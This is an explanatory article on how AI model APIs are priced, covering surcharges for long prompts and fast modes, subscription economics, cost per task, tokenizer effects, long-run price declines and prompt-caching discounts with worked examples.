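Luna, Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember cost the same for short prompts but different amounts for longer ones. The table gives the cost, in cents, of one request with a 1,000-token answer. It assumes that Meta applies its higher rates to the whole request, as the other two companies do.

| Length of prompt | GPT-6 Luna | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
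| 150,000 tokens | 1.55 | 1.55 | 7.75 |
| 250,000 tokens | 2.55 | 7.65 | 12.75 |
| 400,000 tokens | 8.08 | 12.15 | 20.25 |

With Haiku, a customer who can split a 150,000-token job into two equal requests pays 1.6 cents instead of 7.75. The seller's costs don't jump like that at a particular token, so part of any such price jump is a pricing decision. But long prompts can cost the seller more per token. Many models compare each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the prompt more than doubles the work.

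Epoch AI, a research group, measured how long several larger models took to begin answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, an extra 10,000 tokens added 0.07 seconds to the delay for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds for a prompt of a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, they added 0.13 seconds at either length. OpenAI charged extra for long prompts and Anthropic did not, which matches this difference in how the delay grew.

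Cost explains the size of OpenAI's surcharge less well. On Epoch AI's fitted curves, excluding the fixed delay, reading time per token is 1.7 times as high at 850,000 tokens as at 50,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.1 times as high for Terra, which is close to the doubled input price. Just above the threshold, at 275,000 tokens, it is only 1.2 to 1.3 times as high, but customers still pay double. Time is an imperfect guide to cost, because long prompts also take up memory that could serve other customers. Still, the surcharge looks mostly like cost for very long prompts and partly like price discrimination for those just over the threshold. Luna, a smaller model that Epoch AI didn't test, has the same multipliers as Sol and Terra.

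Haiku's fivefold increase is much harder to explain by cost. Anthropic charges its other current models at a flat rate up to a million tokens, and the two Claude models that Epoch AI tested showed little or no extra work per token. Haiku could have a different design or run on servers with less memory, but it is more likely that Anthropic matches Luna's price on short, simple jobs, where customers compare prices closely, and charges more for long ones, where many customers would otherwise need Sonnet. Even at the higher rate, Haiku costs a quarter as much as Sonnet. Ember's threefold increase lies between the two, and no measurements are available to test whether cost explains it.

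### Paying double for speed

Moonshot sells a "Highspeed" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price. Anthropic also charges double for fast mode on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which write up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI charges double for Fast mode and triple for Ultrafast. (Discounts for customers who can wait are a separate matter.)

Faster replies cost more to produce because they usually require smaller batches. The batched server in the previous section produced 10,000 tokens a second in total, or 40 a second for each customer. Suppose another server, with faster memory and the same rent, serves 50 customers at 100 tokens a second each. Its customers get their answers 2.5 times as fast, but its total output is only 5,000 tokens a second, so each token costs twice as much. The higher cost would then account for all of the double price. If the fast server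 produced 8,000 tokens a second instead, the cost per token would rise by only a quarter, and most of the premium would be extra margin.

McDougall and Sankaralingam model a seller that offers both speeds. Customers differ in how much they will pay, how many tasks they have and how quickly an answer loses value as they wait. If faster chips help impatient customers more than patient ones, the seller can set prices at which each group picks the version meant for it. That condition held in 83% of 105 configurations based on two generations of Nvidia chips. When the cost of chips was a large share of a request's value, offering two versions earned 26% to 66% more profit than offering the best single version. When the faster chips cost only a little more and requests were very valuable, the seller did best by serving every customer on the faster chips.

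These are calculations for a seller without competitors, not observations of a market. They do show that the ordinary version isn't a damaged good in the strict sense, because serving customers more slowly saves the seller money.

Sellers don't publish how much output they give up for speed, but their prices offer some clues. Moonshot charges no extra for cached input on the fast version, which is consistent with a premium based on cost because the server has already processed that text. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, double the price of cached input as well. OpenAI also applies the same twofold multiplier to every model from Luna to Astra, although the cost of speed probably varies with a model's size. On 1 March 2027, it will raise the price of Ultrafast on its GPT-6.2 models from three times the standard price to six. The double price probably covers a real cost, though outsiders can't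 separate that cost from the margin, and the planned Ultrafast increase is a commercial choice.

### Subscriptions and heavy users

Unlike API price lists, monthly subscriptions charge a fixed fee in advance and then nothing per token, up to a limit. In March 2026, Anthropic's plans for individuals ran from Pro, at $20 a month, to Max 20x, at $200. The plans gave access to the same family of models but allowed different amounts of use, and a question to Opus used several times as much of the allowance as one to Sonnet. If Max 20x offers 20 times as much use as Pro, as its name suggests, heavy users pay half as much per token, in line with the theory.

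A subscription's usage limit works as a token budget even when the seller doesn't state it in tokens. When OpenAI cut its API prices for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in July 2026, it left subscription prices and quotas unchanged and made those two models use fewer credits.

Subscribers know their bill in advance, and the seller gets steady income, much of it from people who never reach their limit. But an extra request costs subscribers nothing, so they have reason to send it even if the answer is worth less to them than it costs the seller to provide. Someone who asks a few questions a day soon runs out of them, but a subscriber whose software works through the night can keep sending requests.

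Suppose a $20 monthly plan has nine light users, who each cost $2 a month to serve, for every heavy user who costs $40. The average cost is $5.80, so the plan is very profitable. But light users could buy the same tokens through the API for $5, assuming a 60% margin. If enough of them leave that heavy users make up more than 47% of subscribers, the plan loses money. Raising the fee would drive away more light users and make the problem worse. Economists call this adverse selection, and it also affects health insurance, where the people most eager to buy are often the most expensive to cover.

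Tighter limits reduce the losses but make the plan less attractive to its heaviest users. Sellers can instead offer larger plans at higher fees, or charge for extra use, as GitHub's Copilot does with a fixed price per request beyond the monthly allowance. They can also remove the most expensive model from the flat fee. In June 2026, Gizmodo reported that Anthropic would let subscribers use Fable 5 within their existing allowances only until 23 June, and planned to charge for it by use after that.

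## Price per token, price per task and price for a given ability

The prices so far have mostly been prices per token: what a seller charges for a million tokens, on its list or after discounts. A law firm cares more about the price per task, which is the whole cost of getting one contract summarised:

price per task = (fresh input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

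If the job takes several requests, the firm adds up their costs. A third measure, the price for a given ability, is the lowest price on a given date of any model that reaches a fixed standard, such as a score of 60 on a particular test. It falls when somebody releases a cheaper model that meets the standard, even if the prices of existing models don't change.

The three measures moved in different directions in September 2026. At the start of the month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the same list price per token as Fable 5, with cached input 75% cheaper. The price per task still rose by 20%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured an average of $3.76 per task at the highest setting, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, because Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the same list price as Fable, and the price of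 Fable 5.1's level of ability fell by more than half. On a revised set of tests, Astra matched Fable 5.1's score for $3.26 per task instead of $7.63, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

### When the tokenizer changes

A list price sets the cost of each token, but the number of tokens in a contract depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers can change the tokenizer when they release a new model. If the new tokenizer splits the same contract into 30% more tokens, reading the contract costs 30% more at the same list price.

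Anthropic changed its tokenizer in spring 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 but kept Opus 4.6's prices of $5 and $25. The company said the new tokenizer improved the model's understanding of its input, and that the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Willison found a larger increase for English prose. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 3,347 tokens, 1.42 times the 2,356 it took on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ratio was 1.33 for the Spanish version, 1.28 for a long Python program and 1.01 for the Chinese version. Willison also found that a 30-page PDF took only 8% more tokens than on Opus 4.6.

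At the English rate, the law firm's 10,000-token contract becomes 14,200 tokens, and reading it costs 7.1 cents instead of 5. The cost would barely change for a Chinese firm.

A new tokenizer can also cancel out most of a discount. Claude Sonnet 5 came out in June with an introductory input price of $2, a third less than Sonnet 4.6's $3. But its tokenizer produced 1.42 times as many tokens from the English declaration as Sonnet 4.6's did, so text that used to cost $3 cost $2.84, a saving of about 5%. Tokenizer changes probably didn't affect OpenAI's recent price changes. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “tokenization”*, cites an experiment in which the same text came to 44,794 tokens for seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family.

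### Users who moved to a newer model

Token counts alone don't show how much a bill changes, because a new model may also write longer or shorter answers. OpenRouter, a model router, can observe both. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville studied OpenRouter customers whose most-used model changed from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The comparison covers more than a million text requests.

Summerville needed a unit that didn't change with the tokenizer, and so divided what customers actually paid by OpenRouter's own token count. OpenRouter counts every four ordinary English characters as one token, and any other character, such as a Chinese character or an emoji, as a whole token. Relative to this count, Anthropic's count rose by 32% to 45% from one model to the next.

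*GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) repeated the comparison for customers who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI kept the same tokenizer family but doubled the list price, from $2.50 to $5 for input and from $15 to $30 for output. The table shows the changes in median answer length and average cost per million OpenRouter tokens.

| Prompt length in tokens | Opus 4.7, answer | Opus 4.7, cost | GPT-5.5, answer | GPT-5.5, cost |
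|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | −62% | −1.6% | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000–10,000 | +4% | +27.2% | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000–25,000 | +30% | +25.2% | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000–50,000 | +13% | +21.3% | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000–128,000 | +19% | +11.9% | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | +26% | +15.3% | −34% | +85% |

With Opus 4.7, costs rose by 12% to 27% for all but the shortest prompts. Costs rose less than token counts, largely because many of the extra tokens were cached input, which costs a tenth as much as uncached input. Prompts under 2,000 tokens became slightly cheaper because their median answer shrank from 302 tokens to 114, and output makes up a large part of the bill when the prompt is short.

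Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* gives a similar estimate from different data. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, looked at 17,000 users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code who had made the same move. After adjusting for the type and amount of work each person did, it estimated an average increase of 17%. The increase was smaller for people whose work involved more reasoning.

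Costs rose by 49% to 92% with GPT-5.5, less than the doubled list price would suggest. Summerville attributes the difference to shorter answers for long prompts, but these can explain only part of it. At the old price, reading a 128,000-token prompt cost 3.2 cents even if all of it was cached at a tenth of the normal rate, while a 215-token answer cost 0.3 cents. Making that answer a third shorter saves about a tenth of a cent, though a few very long answers could matter more than the median suggests. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, costs rose by only 69% even though the median answer grew by half. A larger share of cached input would explain both results, but the study gives no cache figures for GPT-5.5.

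Both OpenRouter studies follow the same customers before and after they switch models, so a change in the mix of users can't explain the results. But these customers chose to switch, which can bias the estimates. Suppose a new model would raise costs by 10% for half of all customers and by 40% for the other half, an average of 25%. If everyone in the first half switches but only a fifth of the second half does, the average increase among switchers is 15%. The estimates can also be too high, if people switch just as they start a harder project and send the new model more demanding work.

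The GPT-5.5 study's dates are also a problem, because it compares 21–23 April, a Tuesday to a Thursday, with 25–28 April, which includes a weekend, when people may use AI for different things. A better study would send identical requests to both models, or compare customers who switched with those who stayed on the old model over the same days.

Benchmarks send identical requests to each model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor*, Artificial Analysis found that its tests cost only 20% more to run on GPT-5.5 than on the previous model. These tests require a lot of reasoning, so a model that writes less probably saves more on them than on a typical OpenRouter request, where the median answer is one or two hundred tokens long.

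The cost per million tokens also does not reflect how many requests a job took. If Opus 4.7 finished the work in fewer attempts, its users could have paid more per token but less per task.

### The cost of a finished task

Prices per token and per task diverge mainly because of reasoning tokens, which sellers bill as output. Developers train models to work through a problem in writing before answering, by splitting it into steps, trying an approach and checking the result. The model can then use each step when it writes the next, which helps most on hard problems.

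Customers can often choose how much a model reasons. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, and Artificial Analysis ran its full set of tests at each one.

| Effort | Output tokens, all tests | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 18.2 million | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 54.3 million | 57 | 19.2 |

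Moving from low to medium uses about 8 million more tokens and adds nine points, while moving from extra high to maximum uses 22 million more tokens and adds two points.

A new model can cost less than the old one at one effort level and more at another. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it cut the list price by 20%. At high effort, the cost of Willison's usual drawing of a pelican on a bicycle fell from 18.37 cents to 11.55 cents. At maximum effort, it rose from 63.21 cents to 88.71 cents because the new model wrote about 22,000 tokens instead of about 13,000. Each figure is for a single drawing, and another attempt could cost a different amount.

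Artificial Analysis gets steadier figures by adding up the cost of running its whole set of tests on each model. It uses the seller's own token counts, so a tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens raises the total, and it prices cached input using the seller's cache hit rate in normal use. These are some of the totals that Willison reproduced in October, with the list prices at the time.

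| Model and effort | Input / output price | Cost of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | $2 / $10 | $2,407 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | $10 / $50 | $5,324 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum | $2 / $10 | $7,260 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | $4 / $20 | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | $10 / $50 | $13,129 |

Sonnet's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, but the tests cost 36% more to run on Sonnet. Argon and Sonnet had the same list price, but the cost of running the tests on them differed threefold. The tests cost $2,407 on Argon, of which $815 was for reasoning, $313 for answers and the rest for input. Google's price increase on 1 December would raise Argon's total to $4,814 if the model used the same number of tokens.

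In June 2026 Artificial Analysis began publishing a cost per task, which it first calculated by dividing total cost by the number of tasks. It now uses an average across tests, weighted as in its overall score, according to its *AI Trends*. The cost includes both failed and successful tasks.

The November figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, its page on GPT-6 Astra, and charts that Willison copied. The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol follows from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts Sol's cost per task at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's.

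| Model and effort | Input / output price | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | $8 / $40 | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | $10 / $50 | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 57 | about $0.94 |
| Muse Ember, maximum | $0.10 / $0.50 | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extra high | $0.10 / $0.50 | about 35 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, extra high | $0.10 / $0.50 | about 24 | $0.10 |

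Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Ember per token and about 190 times as much per task. It wrote 275 million tokens in the tests, so its output alone cost $11,000. An Artificial Analysis page on Fable 5.1 lists 110 million tokens and $10.85 per task. Anthropic cut its list price by 20% in November, but if the figures for the two Fable models come from the same version of the tests, the cost per task at the top setting more than doubled.

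Costs per task are comparable only when they come from the same set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task rose from $3.26 in September to $6.24 on the current tests, although its list price never changed.

### What a given ability costs

Measuring the price of an ability requires a score that means the same thing for every model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of it. Most tests yield a percentage, but the office test with the largest weight gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. For this test, graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements and compare pairs of models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. The test makes up 15% of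 the index, so a model with that rating gets 7.5 of a possible 15 points.

On a single version of the index, the price of a given ability can fall very quickly. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and cost $2.75 per task. Artificial Analysis reported that by mid-July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of it for $1.04 per task. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score eleven weeks after Astra's release, for about 85% less. Most of that saving comes from Sol's list price, which is a fifth of Astra's.

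Longer comparisons are harder because the tests keep changing. Fable 5.1 scored 66 at the start of September and 53 on the revised index a week later. To get around this, Artificial Analysis launched a second measure in October, the Progress Index, which uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. In its simplest form, the chance that a model of ability *a* solves a problem of difficulty *d* is:

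1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Epoch AI's index works similarly. According to the website Globaia, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. Epoch AI refits the scale as new results arrive, so an old model's score can move by a few points.

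### The long fall in prices

The best-known long-run figure is a 600-fold fall in the price per million input tokens, from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) takes both prices from its data, which cover the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on 28 March 2026, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, and 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 that Du collected by hand.

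Gemini 2.0 Flash is a much better model than GPT-3, so the price per token of GPT-3's ability fell by at least the difference between their prices. But this comparison is between the most expensive early model and one of the cheapest later ones. It implies that prices halved every six months, while a trend fitted to 60 of the prices shows them halving every 1.3 years.

Du also estimates that the cost of equivalent quality fell by 99.3%, or about 140-fold, between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. This measure is closer to a price for a given ability. But Du's index of productivity, which compares models' quality scores with their prices, rises only about ninefold over the same period, and Du doesn't explain the difference. The quality scores are Du's rough composite of benchmark results.

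The "tiered" part of the title refers to a separate trend for each class of model. Du fits the curve

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ · e^(−*λt*)

where *P*₀ is the starting price, *t* is time in years and *λ* is the rate of decline. The price halves every ln 2 / *λ* years. For the cheapest models *λ* is 0.629, which gives 1.10 years. The halving time is 1.55 years for the middle class and 3.59 years for the most expensive. Du compares these with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

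The curves fit loosely, accounting for 19% of the variation in log prices among cheap models, 31% in the middle class and 3% at the top. The classes are a bigger problem, because Du defines them by price. A model counts as a flagship only if its input costs more than $5, so any flagship whose price falls below that leaves the class, which makes the class seem to get cheaper slowly. Du also applies the rule inconsistently, using GPT-4 at $30 as the starting point of the middle class, which should stop at $5.

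Du attributes the persistently high prices at the top of the market to reasoning models, which cost 31.5 times as much per token as other models on average. That average covers four quarters, with one reasoning model in each, and the quarterly ratio ranges from 0.51 to 83. The lowest ratio comes from the quarter when DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55.

The paper also looks for a date when the trend changed, using a Chow test. The test fits one line to all 60 log prices, then separate lines to the prices before and after a possible break:

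*F* = ((*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / 2) / ((*S*₁ + *S*₂) / 56)

*S* is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums around the separate lines. The 2 is the number of coefficients in a line, and the 56 is the 60 prices minus the four coefficients of the two lines. A large *F* means two lines fit much better than one. Du tried every candidate date and found the highest *F*, 5.74, at 1 May 2024, with 16 prices before it and 44 after. The paper puts the probability of chance alone producing a value that high at 0.005.

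The probability of 0.005 is right only for a date chosen in advance. With 20 independent dates to choose from, the chance that at least one would reach the same level is about 0.1. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower than 0.1 but well above 0.005. Something probably changed around then, since OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4o mini all arrived at low prices between May and July 2024. The test can't establish Du's conclusion that competition caused the change.

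### What the index leaves out

Any price for a given ability depends on the choice of tests. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English and gives a quarter of its weight to science, so it may rank models differently from a law firm that wants contracts summarised, or a Chinese firm whose costs don't rise with the new Claude tokenizer. A model with a higher total can also do worse on individual tests. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the September index but did worse on one of its tests, which covered work tasks from 44 occupations.

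Developers may also train their models on published test questions, which would make an ability look cheaper than it is. Since October, private questions or answers have accounted for 60% of the index. Headline scores usually come from a model's highest effort level, but GPT-6 Astra's default is medium, so customers who use the default may get less ability, and pay less, than the headline figures suggest.

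Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a comparison of price and ability can depend on the tests. On 23 October it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and ahead of both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. At $2 and $10, half of Opus's list price, it seemed to offer nearly the best ability on the market. Four days later Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of the index, on which Opus 5.5 still scored 58 but Kimi scored 46.

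## Discounts for repeated input

The formula for the price of a task has a separate term for cached input, and that term can cover nearly all the tokens in a long job. A model has no memory between requests, so when a lawyer asks a second question about a contract, the firm's software has to resend the contract, the first question and the first answer, followed by the new question.

Input repeats most with agents, programs that let a model do a job in many steps, such as reading files and running searches. Each step is a new request that begins with a copy of everything so far, so a 50-step job sends its opening instructions 50 times. Sellers can save their work from one request and reuse it in the next, a method called prompt caching, so they charge less for cached input.

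### What the seller stores

For every token it reads, a model computes two lists of numbers in each of its layers, called a key and a value. To process a later token, the model compares it with the earlier keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then uses their values. A server normally clears these stored numbers, known as the KV cache, after sending the answer, but with prompt caching the seller keeps them. OpenAI stores the keys and values but not the text itself. The model still writes a new answer to every request, so the discount applies only to input.

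The seller can reuse these numbers only when a new input starts with the same text, because each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it. If the firm changes the client's name in the first line of a contract, the numbers change for every word after the name but not for the text before it. When DeepSeek (2024) launched its cache, it warned customers that a match beginning in the middle of the input would not count. A firm with many questions about one contract therefore benefits from putting the contract first and the question last.

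The stored numbers take up far more room than the text. Suppose a model needs 100 kilobytes per token, so that a million tokens fill 100 gigabytes. If the $24-an-hour server from the earlier example has 500 gigabytes of fast memory for customers' text, a million stored tokens occupy a fifth of it, which corresponds to $4.80 of the server's hourly price. Renting 100 gigabytes of disk costs roughly $10 a month, or one to two cents an hour, but the server has to load the numbers back into memory before using them.

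Many sellers therefore combine memory with slower storage. Google Cloud keeps stored text in memory until it needs the room, then moves it to slower storage. Microsoft does much the same for OpenAI's models on Azure. DeepSeek uses hard disks, and its models compress their keys and values, which are then cheaper to store. More storage also allows more requests to match stored text, according to *Prefix Cache*, the documentation for UCM, a program that manages such stores.

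### Four price schemes

Google offered the first of these discounts in May 2024. Customers had to set up the cache themselves and, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, pay $4.50 per million tokens per hour of storage. DeepSeek followed in August with a cache that worked automatically and had no storage fee. Anthropic launched its own days later and charged extra for storing text. By October, OpenAI was automatically halving the price of repeated input. Willison recorded each launch in *10 posts tagged “prompt-caching”*.

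The discounts have since become much larger, but more sellers now charge extra for the first use, called a write, when the seller processes and stores the text. OpenAI introduced such a charge with GPT-5.6 in 2026, and Google Cloud will start pricing cache writes on 12 January 2027. The table gives current prices for writes and for later uses, called reads, as multiples of the normal input price. Each multiple is the full price of those tokens, not a surcharge.

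| Seller | How caching starts | Write | Read | Storage fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer asks for it | 1.25 for 5 minutes, 2 for an hour | 0.025 on Fable 5.2, 0.05 on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.1 on Haiku 5.5 | None |
| OpenAI | Automatic | 1.25 for 30 minutes, 2.5 for 12 hours | 0.05 on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 0.1 on Luna | None |
| Google | Automatic, or customer asks for it | 1 until 12 January | 0.05 on Gemini 4 Argon, 0.1 on Gemini 3 models | Only for caches the customer asks for |
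| DeepSeek | Automatic | 1 | About 0.03 on V4 | None |

DeepSeek's multiple comes from its *Models & Pricing* as of September 2026, after the company raised its cached prices in August. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, which compares sellers, listed the newer V4.1 Flash at $0.30 for fresh input and $0.006 for cached input, a multiple of 0.02.

Anthropic's customers can ask for a cache by adding one field to a request. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, each use of the cached text restarts its lifetime at no extra charge, but the lifetime runs from the start of the request. With a five-minute lifetime, a reply that takes four minutes to write leaves the customer about one minute to send the next request. At OpenAI, a read extends the 30-minute lifetime but doesn't restart the 12-hour one. Google's automatic cache lasts at most 24 hours and usually less. According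 to Google's *Context caching*, the company guarantees savings only for caches that customers ask for, which last an hour unless the customer chooses otherwise.

Short prompts get no discount. The minimum is 512 tokens on Anthropic's current models and 1,024 on OpenAI's. Google requires 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, on its recent Gemini 3 models. Under DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, a request has to match a stored unit completely to get the discount.

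The write charge pays for storage and a guaranteed discount, not for extra reading, since the server has to process the text once in any case. The American host DeepInfra's ordinary cache is automatic but offers no guarantee, while customers who pay a write premium can count on the discount for five minutes or an hour. OpenAI's cache lifetime likewise determines who qualifies for the cached price, and the company doesn't promise that its servers will still hold the stored numbers.

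Cost only partly explains the price of cached input. Caching saves more computation per token on a larger model, which might justify a larger discount for Fable than for Haiku. But cached tokens are priced at exactly $0.20 per million on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and at most hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although fresh input costs $8 on Fable and $2 on Kimi. Four such different models are unlikely to cost the same to serve from storage.

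### When caching pays

Suppose the firm sends a text once and then reuses it *n* times. In multiples of the normal price, this costs 1 + *n* without caching. With a write price of *w* and a read price of *r*, it costs *w* + *rn*. Caching is cheaper when *w* + *rn* < 1 + *n*, or

*n* > (*w* − 1) / (1 − *r*)

The top of the fraction is the extra cost of the first use, and the bottom is the saving on each later one.

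| Write price | Read price | Break-even *n* | Reuses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.025 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 1.03 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 1.58 | 2 |

If the customer reuses the text only once, caching saves money when the write costs 1.25 times the normal price but not when it costs twice the normal price, because processing the text twice without caching costs as much as that write alone. A lower read price hardly changes the break-even point, but it cuts the total cost considerably when the customer reuses the text often. For one write at 1.25 and nine reads, the customer pays 2.15 times the normal price of the text at a read price of 0.1 and 1.48 times at Fable's 0.025, compared with 10 times without caching.

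A firm that stores many texts will reuse only some of them. By the same algebra, caching breaks even when reads make up (*w* − 1) / (*w* − *r*) of cache traffic, which is about 22% for a write price of 1.25 and a read price of 0.1. *Introducing explicit prompt caching for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, an Amazon article reposted by the college HKU SPACE, gives a threshold of roughly 20%. With a write price of 2, the break-even share rises to 53%.

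Google charges for storage by the hour. If a million tokens cost *p* as fresh input and *s* an hour to store, an hour of storage adds *s*/*p* to the top of the fraction. In August 2026, Google charged $2 for fresh input on shorter prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro and $4.50 an hour for storage, so the customer had to reuse the text three times within the hour to save money. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the prices were $0.75 and $0.50, so one reuse was enough.

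The formula counts only reuses that occur before the cached text is deleted. Suppose the law firm has 20,000 tokens of standing instructions and sends GPT-6.2 Astra a request every 45 minutes, 12 times in a working day. Reading the instructions costs $1.92 a day without caching. If OpenAI deletes the cached copy after 30 minutes, the firm pays for a new write with each request, and the cost rises to $2.40. If one write keeps the instructions cached for 12 hours, the other 11 requests can read from the cache, and the cost falls to $0.49.

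Very low read prices also let customers keep text in the cache for an hour without paying for the longer lifetime. Anthropic lets them restart the five-minute lifetime by sending a request that reads the stored text and produces no answer. About a dozen such requests cover an hour. On Fable 5.2, they add 12 × 0.025 = 0.3 to the write price of 1.25, for a total of 1.55, compared with 2 for the one-hour lifetime. On Haiku, where the read price is 0.1, the total would be 2.45, so the one-hour lifetime is cheaper.

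Because caching requires a minimum length, a firm whose instructions are too short to cache may save money by making them longer. In OpenAI's example, ten requests with the same 221-token opening cost more than ten with the same 1,024-token opening, because only the longer opening can be read from the cache at 0.1 times the normal input price. OpenAI suggests adding useful examples to reach the minimum.

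### A session of 50 calls

Take an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents and adds 2,000 tokens with every further call. The first call sends 20,000 tokens, the second 22,000 and the fiftieth 118,000. The total is

50 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 3,450,000

Only 118,000 of these tokens are new. The other 3,332,000, or 97%, are repeats.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's normal price of $8 per million tokens, the input would cost $27.60. With repeated text at $0.40, the new text costs $0.94 and the repeated text $1.33, for a total of $2.28. If the cached price were $0.80, a tenth of the normal price, the total would be $3.61. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to write text to the cache for 30 minutes, which raises the cost of the new text to $1.18 and the total from $2.28 to $2.51. The effective price is then $0.73 per million input tokens, less than a tenth of the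 list price.

The next table gives the same calculation for other models, including any write charges. It assumes that every repeat qualifies for the discount and that all the models split the text into the same number of tokens.

| Model | Without caching | New text | Repeated text | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $34.50 | $1.48 | $3.33 | $4.81 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $27.60 | $1.18 | $1.33 | $2.51 |
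| Claude Fable 5.2 | $27.60 | $1.18 | $0.67 | $1.85 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $13.80 | $0.59 | $0.67 | $1.26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $13.80 | $0.47 | $0.67 | $1.14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $6.90 | $0.24 | $0.67 | $0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.04 | $0.04 | $0.02 | $0.06 |

List prices are a poor guide to these totals. GPT-6.2 Astra's list price is 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, but the input for this session costs 48% less because the cached price fell from $1.00 to $0.40. Fresh input costs four times as much on Fable as on Kimi, but the session costs only about twice as much.

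Caching also makes output a larger share of the bill. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, Astra's output costs $1.00, which is less than 4% of the bill without caching and 28% with it. A customer who already caches well may therefore save more by asking for shorter answers than by trimming the documents.

The savings depend on the hit rate, the share of input tokens that get the cached price. In the ideal session it is 97%. If it fell to 90% and the rest were charged as cache writes, Astra's input would cost $4.69 instead of $2.51, because a token that misses the cache costs 25 times as much as one that hits it.

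Measured hit rates vary with the kind of work. OpenAI reports more than 90% for an agent that keeps adding to the same conversation, and about 70% for a program that grades one conversation at a time against a fixed set of rules. It presents these as possible outcomes of well-arranged requests, so an ordinary agent may do worse. Willison saw 98% on one request in a long chain of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. On DeepSeek's own servers in early 2025, the rate was a little over half, but that figure covered all customers, including people who asked only one question.

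### What breaks a cache

Any change near the start of a request loses the customer the discount on everything after it. Anthropic puts descriptions of the agent's tools first in each request, then standing instructions, then the conversation. Changing a tool's description therefore invalidates the whole cache. Turning web search on or off, or switching to fast mode, invalidates the cache for the instructions and the conversation. Adding an image invalidates it only for the conversation.

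Developers can break the cache by accident. A program that writes the current time at the top of every request never gets a cache hit. Programming languages such as Swift and Go can change the order of items in a tool request, which prevents a match. Requests sent at the same moment can't share a new cache, because Anthropic makes it available only once the first reply has begun. If all 50 calls in the Astra session missed the cache and were each charged for a cache write, the input would cost $34.50, a quarter more than without caching.

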